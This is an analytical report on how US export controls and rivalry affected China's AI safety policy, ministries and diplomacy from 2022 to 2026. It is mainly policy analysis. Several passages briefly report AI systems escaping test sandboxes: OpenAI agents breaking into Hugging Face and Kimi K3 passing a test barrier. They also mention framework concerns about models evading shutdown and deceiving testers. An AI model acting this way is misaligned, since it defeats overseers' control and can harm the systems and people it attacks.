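| July 2025: Washington agrees to H20 sales | September 2025: Framework 2.0 | Stronger: human control comes first in a list of principles |
| January 2026: Washington eases H200 sales | May to September 2026: agent policy, Xi's speech, Framework 3.0 | Stronger: evading shutdown, deceiving testers, self-improvement |
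| 16 November 2026: controls on rented chips | 19 November 2026: Xi's talks with Trump | Much the same: AI should stay under human control |

China's language on AI safety did not weaken after any of the controls. The last case is the clearest because so little time passed between the control and the statement. Three days after Washington announced its rule on rented computing power, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

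But these comparisons can't show that pressure had no effect. There are only six, several have months between the two events, and the language was getting stronger throughout, so almost any US action would have been followed by a stronger text. Despite the close timing in October 2023, the content of Xi's global initiative can't have been a reply to the new controls, because he could hardly have prepared it overnight. And nobody knows whether Chinese leaders would have used stronger language sooner if relations had been friendlier.

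The controls do seem to have changed other parts of the texts. Demands for self-reliance in chips, complaints about overstretched national security and the inclusion of export controls in a list of AI risks all suggest that Chinese officials feel threatened by American policy. That supports the third link of the feedback claim, from US policy to Chinese threat perception. There is less support for the fourth link, in which threatened leaders put speed ahead of safety, because Xi asked for more of both in April 2025.

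Officials can give priority to both speed and safety in a speech, but a laboratory short of chips has to decide how many to use for safety tests. If American pressure changed that decision, the change might never appear in official texts.

Sheehan reports a Party saying that makes this even harder to detect: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Officials who believe it see falling behind the United States as a security risk and racing as a way to reduce that risk. American pressure could then lead them to use the language of *anquan* to argue for speed, without using the word any less often.

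### Other reasons for the change

ChatGPT, which Zeng says alarmed Beijing, explains the wording of the 2023 texts better than the chip controls do. OpenAI released it in November 2022, weeks after the first controls. Both came before the Politburo's statement, but the Politburo wrote about general AI, and regulators then wrote rules for products like ChatGPT. Sheehan also finds that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk picked up quickly in the first half of 2023.

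Regime security, which Zeng also describes, explains much of the binding law. It explains the later frameworks less well, because a government can censor chatbots without worrying about self-improving AI.

By 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had released powerful models that anyone could download and modify for free. Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 pays new attention to such models because Chinese developers were spreading them so fast. Since this concern came from Chinese companies' own success, a tougher or gentler American policy would not obviously have changed it, although the companies might have had less reason to compete through free models if they had been able to buy more chips.

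Chinese official texts reflected the AI incidents of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later TC260 described the same behaviour in version 3.0, citing industry reports. Researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also got past a test barrier at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

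American companies thus influenced what Chinese officials wrote about AI risk, but through accidents rather than hostility. Accidents and hostility are harder to separate in the case of Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. He wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Infobae reports that he also described AI as a new field of rivalry between great powers. Chen wanted closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing power and both civilian and military uses. An official like him may ask for stronger safeguards because he fears the United States, which is the opposite of what the feedback claim predicts. Chen may have had little to add about misalignment in Chinese systems.

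Talking about AI safety also gives China a diplomatic advantage. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in July 2026, has 29 member countries. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He can easily sound responsible beside an American president who opposes almost any regulation. At the White House in September, according to the Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi spoke of a duty to keep AI under human control on the same day that Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen two months later, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in any form, as Daily Sabah reports.

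Diplomats also adjust their words to please other governments. When the American account of the September summit replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a Chinese spokesman replied that China respected the wording, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин коментира американските изявления относно бъдещето на изкуствения интелект*. This reply does not show that Beijing had changed its mind about how powerful AI will become. Diplomacy may well explain Xi's speeches, but it does little to explain technical instructions about circuit breakers.

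### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Guo Jiakun replied for China on 14 September, objecting to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day, a journalist asked him how China assessed AI's risks. He answered, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also mentioned version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 had released the day before.

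The foreign ministry accepted that AI is dangerous but did not accept the proposed slowdown. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* suggests this is partly because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on technology exports to China. The *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". As quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, its editorial accused him of trying to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. It added that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" everywhere.

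This is the closest the official record comes to an example of the feedback claim. An American proposed restraint and containment together, and Chinese state media treated the restraint as a disguise for the containment. But Beijing had other reasons to refuse. It wants AI for economic growth and national power, and Mint notes that executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown either. The foreign ministry might also have rejected a friendlier proposal, but none was made to test this.

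The American government was no keener on an AI slowdown than the Chinese government. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that China might be among those who wanted to stop American AI. Supporters of each government could therefore believe that a slowdown was the other country's trick.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument from China's lag implies that Beijing should have welcomed Amodei's idea, but Beijing refused it. Beijing might have welcomed it without the chip controls, since a slowdown that left them in place offered China less than the kind of treaty Dodge and Hochberg feared. The refusal also shows how far China's language is from costly restraint, the last step on the scale of seriousness. Chinese officials have become much more explicit about the danger but have not offered to delay any system because of it.

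### What experts in the two countries have published

Chinese and American scientists have agreed in public more often than their governments have. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Lan Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked progress could lead to human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI also signed the recommendations.

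Tse told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Joint statements are bound to suggest agreement, because people who disagree with them don't sign. Sheehan describes more disagreement at the World AI Conference in July 2024. Gao thought AGI was a distant possibility, while Yao and Bowen Zhou, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

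Policy proposals show the difference in ranking more clearly. OhmyNews compares Framework 3.0 with ideas under discussion in the US Congress, such as audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on building superintelligence. The American proposals focus on the capabilities of the most powerful models. Framework 3.0 covers those dangers too, but it also includes political information that threatens official ideology, psychological warfare, damage to cultural diversity and AI's energy use. American and Chinese experts could agree that all these risks are real but disagree about which to work on first.

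Company executives often dominate the American debate, whereas Chinese academics sit on the bodies that advise the government. Sheehan thinks this gives Chinese scientists who worry about AI risk a stronger voice, but Geopolitechs judges in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy. Some of these thinkers have at least built a Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

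If Sheehan is right, contact between scientists may matter more to Chinese policy than chip controls. Much Chinese safety research builds on work from Western universities, and Yao spent three decades at American universities. American hostility could then weaken Chinese concern about AI by keeping scientists apart, even if no official in Beijing decided to care less.

### Censorship, diplomacy or real concern

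Sceptics think Westerners hear what they want to hear in official Chinese language on AI safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that when Chinese officials write about AI safety, their first priority is political control. His example is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. One of the bodies behind the standards treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power in its sample questions.

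Colville connects this to a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the pledge showed a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. But ten of those companies also helped to write the March standards, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in the Party's sense. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised the government's record, and the third recommended some but also praised the government's efforts.

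This is good evidence of what Chinese safety tests currently check, but weaker evidence that officials care about nothing else. The Third Plenum dealt with online content and AI safety separately, and a model that disables its own shutdown script is not a censorship problem. Sheehan and Singer also list among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control.

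The other sceptical argument is that Beijing writes these documents for foreigners, and some evidence supports it. TC260 publishes official English translations, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way to carry out Xi's global initiative. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. The Cyberspace Administration launched it at China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, where China promoted a vague plan for international cooperation on using AI. Ten days after the launch, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

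Sheehan and Singer also point to the first framework's practical results. Within four months of publishing it, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards are already in force. But the ones in force concern labels on AI-generated content, which fits Colville's account as well as theirs. Sheehan and Singer themselves think that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric, and that its talk of safety was mostly symbolic until recently.

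The mandatory standard for AI agents will be a better test than another speech. If regulators finish it and punish companies that ignore it, China will have a binding rule aimed at systems that act against their instructions, but if the final version mainly regulates what agents tell users about Taiwan, Colville will have been right.

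## Bureaucratic politics: who gains in Beijing when Washington turns hostile

How strict the mandatory standard for AI agents is will depend on the officials who write and enforce it. Roughly ten bodies shape Chinese AI policy, and American pressure could help some of them at the expense of others. If it does, Beijing could become more careless about AI even if no leader decides to worry less, because money and authority would go to people whose main job isn't safety.

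### Who makes AI policy in Beijing

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* sorts the main bodies by what an American negotiator could usefully discuss with each. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* adds the leaders behind them. The table combines the two accounts. Its last column is inferred from each body's duties, since ministries rarely publish what they argue for in private.

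| Body | Role in AI | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Control of online content and, more recently, of cyber-attacks and AI agents |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and plans computing infrastructure | Growth and wide use of AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and many technical standards | Strong Chinese suppliers |
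| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on long-term direction and funds research | Breakthroughs in technology that foreigners could withhold |
| Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy | A say in global rules |
| Commerce ministry | Runs export controls and trade policy | Bargaining power in trade disputes |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps test AI for cyber weaknesses | Protection from foreign spying and sabotage |
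| Ministry of Public Security | Polices cybercrime and network security | Public order |

Party commissions rank above the ministries and hold more power. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the Cyberspace Administration also serves as its office. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for economic planning and technology, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose office is in the science ministry. Both men belong to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Party.

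The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct any of the powerful domestic agencies. Sheehan finds this a recurring problem for diplomacy. The Chinese officials who are best at talking to Americans often have little power, while the powerful ones often have little experience of foreigners or interest in meeting them.

The scientists who warn about catastrophic AI risk have access to these officials but no formal authority over policy. Andrew Yao received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. Lan Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The foreign ministry relies on his institute at Tsinghua University for expertise. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI and runs a safety institute in Beijing. Their most experienced political ally is probably Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs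 who also works at Tsinghua.

According to Asia Society, no Chinese body has both the skill to test the most advanced models for catastrophic dangers and the authority to act on the results. (Washington has the same gap.) Chips, by contrast, are a central concern of the planning, industry and science bodies. Someone in Beijing who wants more money for AI safety therefore has to find a patron first, whereas a request for chip funding can go straight to a minister whose job is to provide it.

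### How American pressure could shift power

The argument that hostility shifts power inside the Chinese government has four steps:

1. Washington restricts chips or other technology, and Chinese leaders conclude that they can't rely on foreign suppliers.
2. Self-reliance becomes more urgent, so leaders give more money and authority to the industrial bodies that can deliver it. They also give more to the security bodies that guard Chinese technology and look for foreign threats.
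3. Contact with Americans becomes less useful and more suspicious. Scientists and diplomats whose standing depends on foreign ties lose influence, or have to present AI safety as a matter of national security.
4. When speed and caution conflict, fewer people in the room argue for caution.

This is a specific case of Charles Glaser's point that a state's military policy can strengthen one side in its rival's domestic arguments. China's leaders may care about AI safety as much as before but hear less about it. This can happen without their being angry or irrational.

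Chinese commentators endorse the first step. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among them that further American curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They would have reason to claim this even if it were false, since Washington might drop controls it thought were pointless.

Chip controls may also weaken safety work by making computing power scarce. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese developers lack leading chips for safety evaluation, as well as for training and running models. A safety team without a minister's support is badly placed to compete for the limited supply.

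### How China got its AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of Chinese safety advocates getting something from this bureaucracy. Its founders launched it in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Foreign engagement was a major factor in its creation.

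Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents, and found that the announcement made several Chinese experts want one for China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea and Chinese panellists welcomed it.

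A more practical incentive came from Washington. The Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, due that November. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told the Chinese they would not be considered for an invitation unless they had an institute. Leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to form one.

Several agencies wanted to control China's AI safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up would-be national institutes, and some opened websites that claimed to represent China. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The November meeting passed without an official announcement from Beijing, and the founders finally presented CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

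The government had settled on an association of existing institutions instead of a new agency, so it did not have to pick a winner. The members include:

- research groups at Tsinghua, the university of Yao, Xue and Fu
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both test models
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry that also tests models
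- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another industry ministry body, which coordinates the national chip industry association and does work for military industry

The last of these has little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or officials may have wanted someone to speak for development.

How far the state backs CnAISDA is unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". Sheehan was told that it comes under the planning commission, although it is not formally part of the government. If that is right, the agency in charge of AI's growth is the patron of China's main association for AI safety. This could help the founders get heard by influential officials, or it could help the planning commission stop them from obstructing its work.

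Before CnAISDA's launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* could not determine who led it, or whether anyone did. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget in mid-2025, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA itself tests no models, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

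CnAISDA therefore barely counts as a serious institution. Its launch document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, which went further than the French and Indian governments had when they announced their own institutes the month before. But CnAISDA had no apparent means of measuring whether a system had crossed those thresholds.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. This gave the founders a useful argument at home, since a safety body would help China join those discussions. It also made them vulnerable to American policy, because the argument only works while there are discussions China can join.

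By the summer of 2025, the United States was pulling back from international cooperation on AI safety. The Trump administration had turned from safety to what Vice President JD Vance called "AI opportunity". Its cuts to foreign aid threatened $3.8 million of the $11 million that Washington had promised the international network of AI safety institutes. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List, which made contact with the academy legally awkward. Asia Society adds that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

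If the proposed mechanism were strong, the founders should then have lost influence in China, but there is little sign that they did. Singer and colleagues saw the Politburo's study session in April 2025, the month of the H20 ban, as a hint that the group was influencing China's leaders. The founders also had other foreigners to talk to. Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer gave CnAISDA another chance to meet foreign counterparts, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes.

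The idea that safety advocates must adapt their arguments has more support. In an article about the launch, Fu asked the great powers to cooperate on catastrophic risk, but she also defended open-source AI, a Chinese strength, against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models could be catastrophic. She argued that more people can find the faults in an open model. She may well believe this, as plenty of Western researchers do, but the position is also convenient for a safety advocate who needs the goodwill of officials promoting DeepSeek.

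### Dated changes since 2022

The clearest shifts in authority came in 2023, soon after the first chip controls. That year the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the science ministry its office. The ministry gave up side tasks such as agricultural technology to concentrate on planning, including how to overcome "chokepoints", the technologies that foreigners can cut off.

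This fits the mechanism well. An expert committee of the same ministry wrote the 2021 norm on keeping AI under human control. Since the reorganisation, the ministry has had a smaller role in domestic AI rules. It led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry was in charge when the government issued a final regulation in 2025.

The planning commission also gained power in 2023. According to Sheehan, China's leaders quietly asked it to coordinate AI policy across the government, and from mid-year it was listed second among the agencies signing important AI rules. A new National Data Administration under the commission took over some of the power over data held by the Cyberspace Administration, a regulator, with orders to get more economic use out of the data.

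But Sheehan attributes the commission's new role to the shock of ChatGPT, not the chip controls. The shock came just after Beijing had spent two years cracking down on its own technology companies. Singer and colleagues add that leaders wanted to revive growth after the Covid lockdowns. Both reasons would have existed even if the American government had been friendlier.

The people who have led China's side in international AI meetings have changed as well:

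| Meeting | China's lead |
|---|---|
| November 2023, AI Safety Summit in Britain | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and former AI scientist |
| May 2024, US-China AI talks in Geneva | The foreign ministry's North America department |
| February 2025, AI Action Summit in Paris | Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees the industry ministry |
| September 2026, US-China AI talks in the United States | He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads trade talks with Washington and a former head of the planning commission |

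A scientist gave way to diplomats and then to economic officials, which at first seems to fit the mechanism. The Geneva meeting is the best example. The foreign ministry's arms control department coordinates its AI work, but officials responsible for relations with America led the delegation, and they objected strongly to the chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of a broader effort rather than mainly as technical work on AI.

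The other changes have simpler explanations. Sheehan notes that China's leaders saw Britain's invitation as last-minute, whereas France invited them early and at leader level. The Paris summit also focused less on safety. Direct talks stopped for two years after Geneva. Asia Society thinks the channel did not survive the change of president in Washington mainly because general diplomats and national security staff had run it, rather than bodies with technical skill and authority over advanced AI models.

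He Lifeng's appearance in 2026 is even harder to attribute to hostility, because it came as relations were warming. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced the new dialogue in May. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Beijing was still deciding which ministries would send officials. But Trump had assigned the dialogue to his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks. By September the commerce ministry was announcing the results. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two men had set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and held its first session.

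Washington's choice of negotiator had evidently helped decide who would handle AI for China. This supports the general idea that Washington can influence the balance of power among officials in Beijing. But in this case a friendly act had that effect, and it brought in a man with close ties to the planning commission, the kind of body that American hostility is supposed to help.

### Self-reliance before the chip controls

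China was trying to make its own advanced technology long before October 2022. A national science plan in 2006 called for "indigenous innovation". In 2015 the government's *Made in China 2025* plan set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials within ten years. The national AI plan followed in 2017, and the science ministry probably did most of the writing.

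The national chip fund gives a rough idea of how much changed. The government raised about 139 billion yuan for it in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was almost half as large again as the first, and the third was about 70 per cent larger than the second. This is roughly what one would expect if the controls sped up a policy that was already under way. The comparison isn't clean, because Washington had already cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018 and restricted sales to its larger rival Huawei in 2019. Chip factories have also become more expensive.

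The export controls may have done more to change who supported self-reliance. While Chinese AI companies could buy the best American chips, they had little reason to want inferior domestic ones, whatever the planners preferred. Once Washington stopped the sales, the companies needed Chinese chips too.

That alliance could outlast the pressure that created it. Ten months after Washington eased sales of Nvidia's H200, Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders because China was developing competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The low orders are compatible with two explanations. Beijing may always have meant to stop buying American chips as soon as it could, or three years of controls may have convinced it that American suppliers were unreliable, and a change in licensing policy was not enough to restore its trust.

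### Whether factions matter under Xi

Which agencies gain or lose power matters only if the bureaucracy has some influence over policy. Xi has held power since 2012 and has moved a good deal of authority from the government to Party commissions. If he decides AI policy himself, it hardly matters whether the planning commission has gained influence relative to the science ministry.

Xi's own statements make it hard for any minister to treat AI safety as an American trick. In November 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American rule on rented chips. The same week, Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

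But Xi can't read every test report, so centralised rule makes access to him more valuable. According to Asia Society, he deliberately divided AI among several senior leaders with overlapping portfolios. Cai Qi oversees the internet regulator and has a role in the Party's national security commission, so warnings about AI can reach Xi quickly through him. Ding Xuexiang is responsible for chips, innovation and growth. Pressure from Washington might affect which of the two Xi consults first, even if it doesn't move any money between their agencies.

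The centralisation of power under Xi could make the effect of American hostility either very small or very large. If Xi has already decided, what happens among the ministries will change little. If he hasn't, a foreign shock could alter policy faster than it would in a government where agencies can block one another.

### Security agencies and loss of control

Industrial and security bodies have different reasons to worry about AI, though the proposed mechanism treats them as one group. Industry officials gain from faster adoption and have to answer for delays caused by safety rules. Security officials are more likely to be blamed if an AI system attacks a power grid, so giving their agencies more power could lead to stricter rules.

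The Cyberspace Administration is the strongest example. According to Sheehan, it has extended its work over about two years from political content to cyber-attacks, psychological harm and AI agents. A new AI safety working group in its standards committee, TC260, is writing technical standards for the dangers listed in the second safety framework, including loss of human control. The agency can also require companies to register and test their models before release, which neither the foreign ministry nor CnAISDA can do.

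There is less evidence about the Ministry of State Security. Its minister, Chen Yixin, was alarmed by the damage American models could do to China. A ministry with that concern might insist on strict testing of foreign systems and still help Chinese laboratories build similar ones in secret.

Security agencies are also poor partners for international work. The Cyberspace Administration has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign governments, and an intelligence service is unlikely to tell Americans how a Chinese model failed. If hostility strengthens these bodies, China could end up with stricter rules at home and less cooperation abroad, which would hurt efforts to set up joint testing or an incident hotline. The feedback claim instead predicts that China would become careless about AI risk.

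### How much is inference

Most of what outsiders know about these struggles comes from interviews. Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation. The planning commission's coordinating role has never been made public, and he could not confirm how it works. The claim that CnAISDA comes under the commission rests on what he and others were told. People close to the safety community are also the most likely to talk to foreign researchers, and they have reason to emphasise their influence and the importance of foreign engagement.

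The reorganisation of the science ministry, the chip fund and the changes of negotiator are all on the public record. Their link to American hostility is an inference, and in several cases ChatGPT, slow growth or an American invitation explains the change at least as well. Chip controls probably strengthened the case for self-reliance, but there is much less evidence that they reduced safety advocates' influence.

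The most useful evidence would be the 2023 instruction that gave the planning commission its role, along with the briefing papers behind it. The mechanism has support if those papers focus on the loss of American chips, but very little if they are mostly about ChatGPT. Ministry budgets from before and after October 2022, with separate lines for chips and for safety testing, would show whether funding shifted along with authority. Only records of officials approving or rejecting particular safety proposals could show whether anyone in Beijing lost an argument because of American actions.

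## Observed behaviour: what Beijing did after American moves

Chinese ministries argue in private, but much of what the government does after an American move is public. Since late 2024 it has cut off mineral exports, allowed them again, threatened new measures and joined talks about AI. The table compares what it did after five American moves with what each of Jervis's models predicts.

| American move | Spiral model predicts | Deterrence model predicts | What Beijing did |
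|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024: more chip controls | Retaliation | Caution | Banned exports of several minerals to the United States |
| April 2025: tariffs, then the H20 ban | Retaliation | Caution | Restricted exports of seven rare earths |
| November 2025: Washington suspends some export rules in a trade truce | Matching restraint | New demands | Suspended several of its own controls for a year |
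| January 2026: easier sales of the H200 | Less hurry to replace American chips | Takes the concession and wants more | Chinese companies ordered few H200s, and Beijing agreed in May to talks on AI |
| November 2026: controls on rented chips | Retaliation and colder talks | Caution | Threatened countermeasures, kept minerals flowing and urged joint work on AI risk |

The first three cases look fairly like a spiral that both governments then stopped. The last two fit neither model well.

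### Minerals in exchange for chips

Beijing responded to the December 2024 chip controls that same month with a two-clause notice. The first clause forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The second banned most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Factories need these materials to make semiconductors, satellites and weapons. American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) put China's share of world production at 99 per cent for primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent for natural graphite.

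The ban is poor evidence of whether China is expansionist. The spiral model predicts this kind of retaliation, but an expansionist China that expected Washington to give way would also have retaliated.

In April 2025 Beijing restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) connects this to President Trump's worldwide tariffs. Washington banned the H20 chip in the same month, so anyone looking only at chip policy could easily mistake that ban for the cause. Beijing added more rare-earth restrictions in October. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. In November China suspended several of its measures for a year, and Washington suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted businesses.

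A believer in the spiral model can cite Busan as proof that mutual concessions work. An American hawk would notice that China's export controls had helped pressure Washington into backing down, as The Straits Times explains. If Chinese leaders see it that way, they have learned from an American concession that threats work, which is the deterrence model with the roles reversed.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce came to depend on an unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would let critical minerals flow to the United States. American officials have complained ever since that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still trying to return shipments to "appropriate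 levels" after the leaders met in September 2026.

Beijing also kept the means to tighten its export restrictions again. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had paused only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to the American military remains.

### Chip orders and self-supply

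Washington's largest concession on AI was allowing the sale of H200 chips to China, but Chinese companies ordered few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips, however, and were renting them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. There are at least two possible reasons why companies would rent and smuggle chips when they could buy some legally. Officials may have discouraged them from buying, or the companies may have preferred newer chips than the H200, the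 best that Washington will license for sale to China. Bessent's remark doesn't show which explanation is right, and Beijing often doesn't publish its instructions to companies about purchases.

Either way, the friendly move did not slow China's effort to replace American chips, though a simple version of the spiral model predicts that it would. The hostile move of November 2026 probably sped up that effort. The day after Washington announced its controls on rented chips, shares in the Chinese chip-maker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 per cent, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Shares in two AI developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by more than 6 per cent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two or three years. "The timeline has accelerated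 but hasn't changed," he said.

A supporter of the controls could accept this and still favour them, because they are meant to deny China computing power in the meantime. If Bessent is right about the lag, that period could be long.

### From Geneva to Washington

Beijing has handled talks on AI differently from trade. Chinese officials attended the first meeting on AI between the two governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened its chip controls. They used the meeting to object to those controls.

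In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The next month Washington imposed the new chip controls and Beijing imposed the minerals ban. Direct talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

Two American moves over the following months could have stopped the talks. In early June the Commerce Department closed what it called loopholes in its chip rules. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and urged it to "correct its erroneous practices", in the words of Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but went no further in that statement. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", here meaning training their models on the output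 of American ones. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, notes that Beijing rejected the accusation but still took part in the talks.

Those talks began on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters, where Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours. This round included the first session of the AI dialogue. The commerce ministry confirmed the session on 24 September and counted the meeting as the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In November, some journalists were still describing the first session as a future event.

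After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI: another round in November and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it.

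Wang thinks a near miss at sea led to the channel. On 18 September CNN reported that, earlier in the year, an AI chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the mission called off. The negotiators met in New York two days after CNN's story.

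The only evidence for the connection is the timing. The two governments had agreed on a dialogue four months before CNN's report, and neither has linked the channel to the ship. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments another reason to want a way of warning each other.

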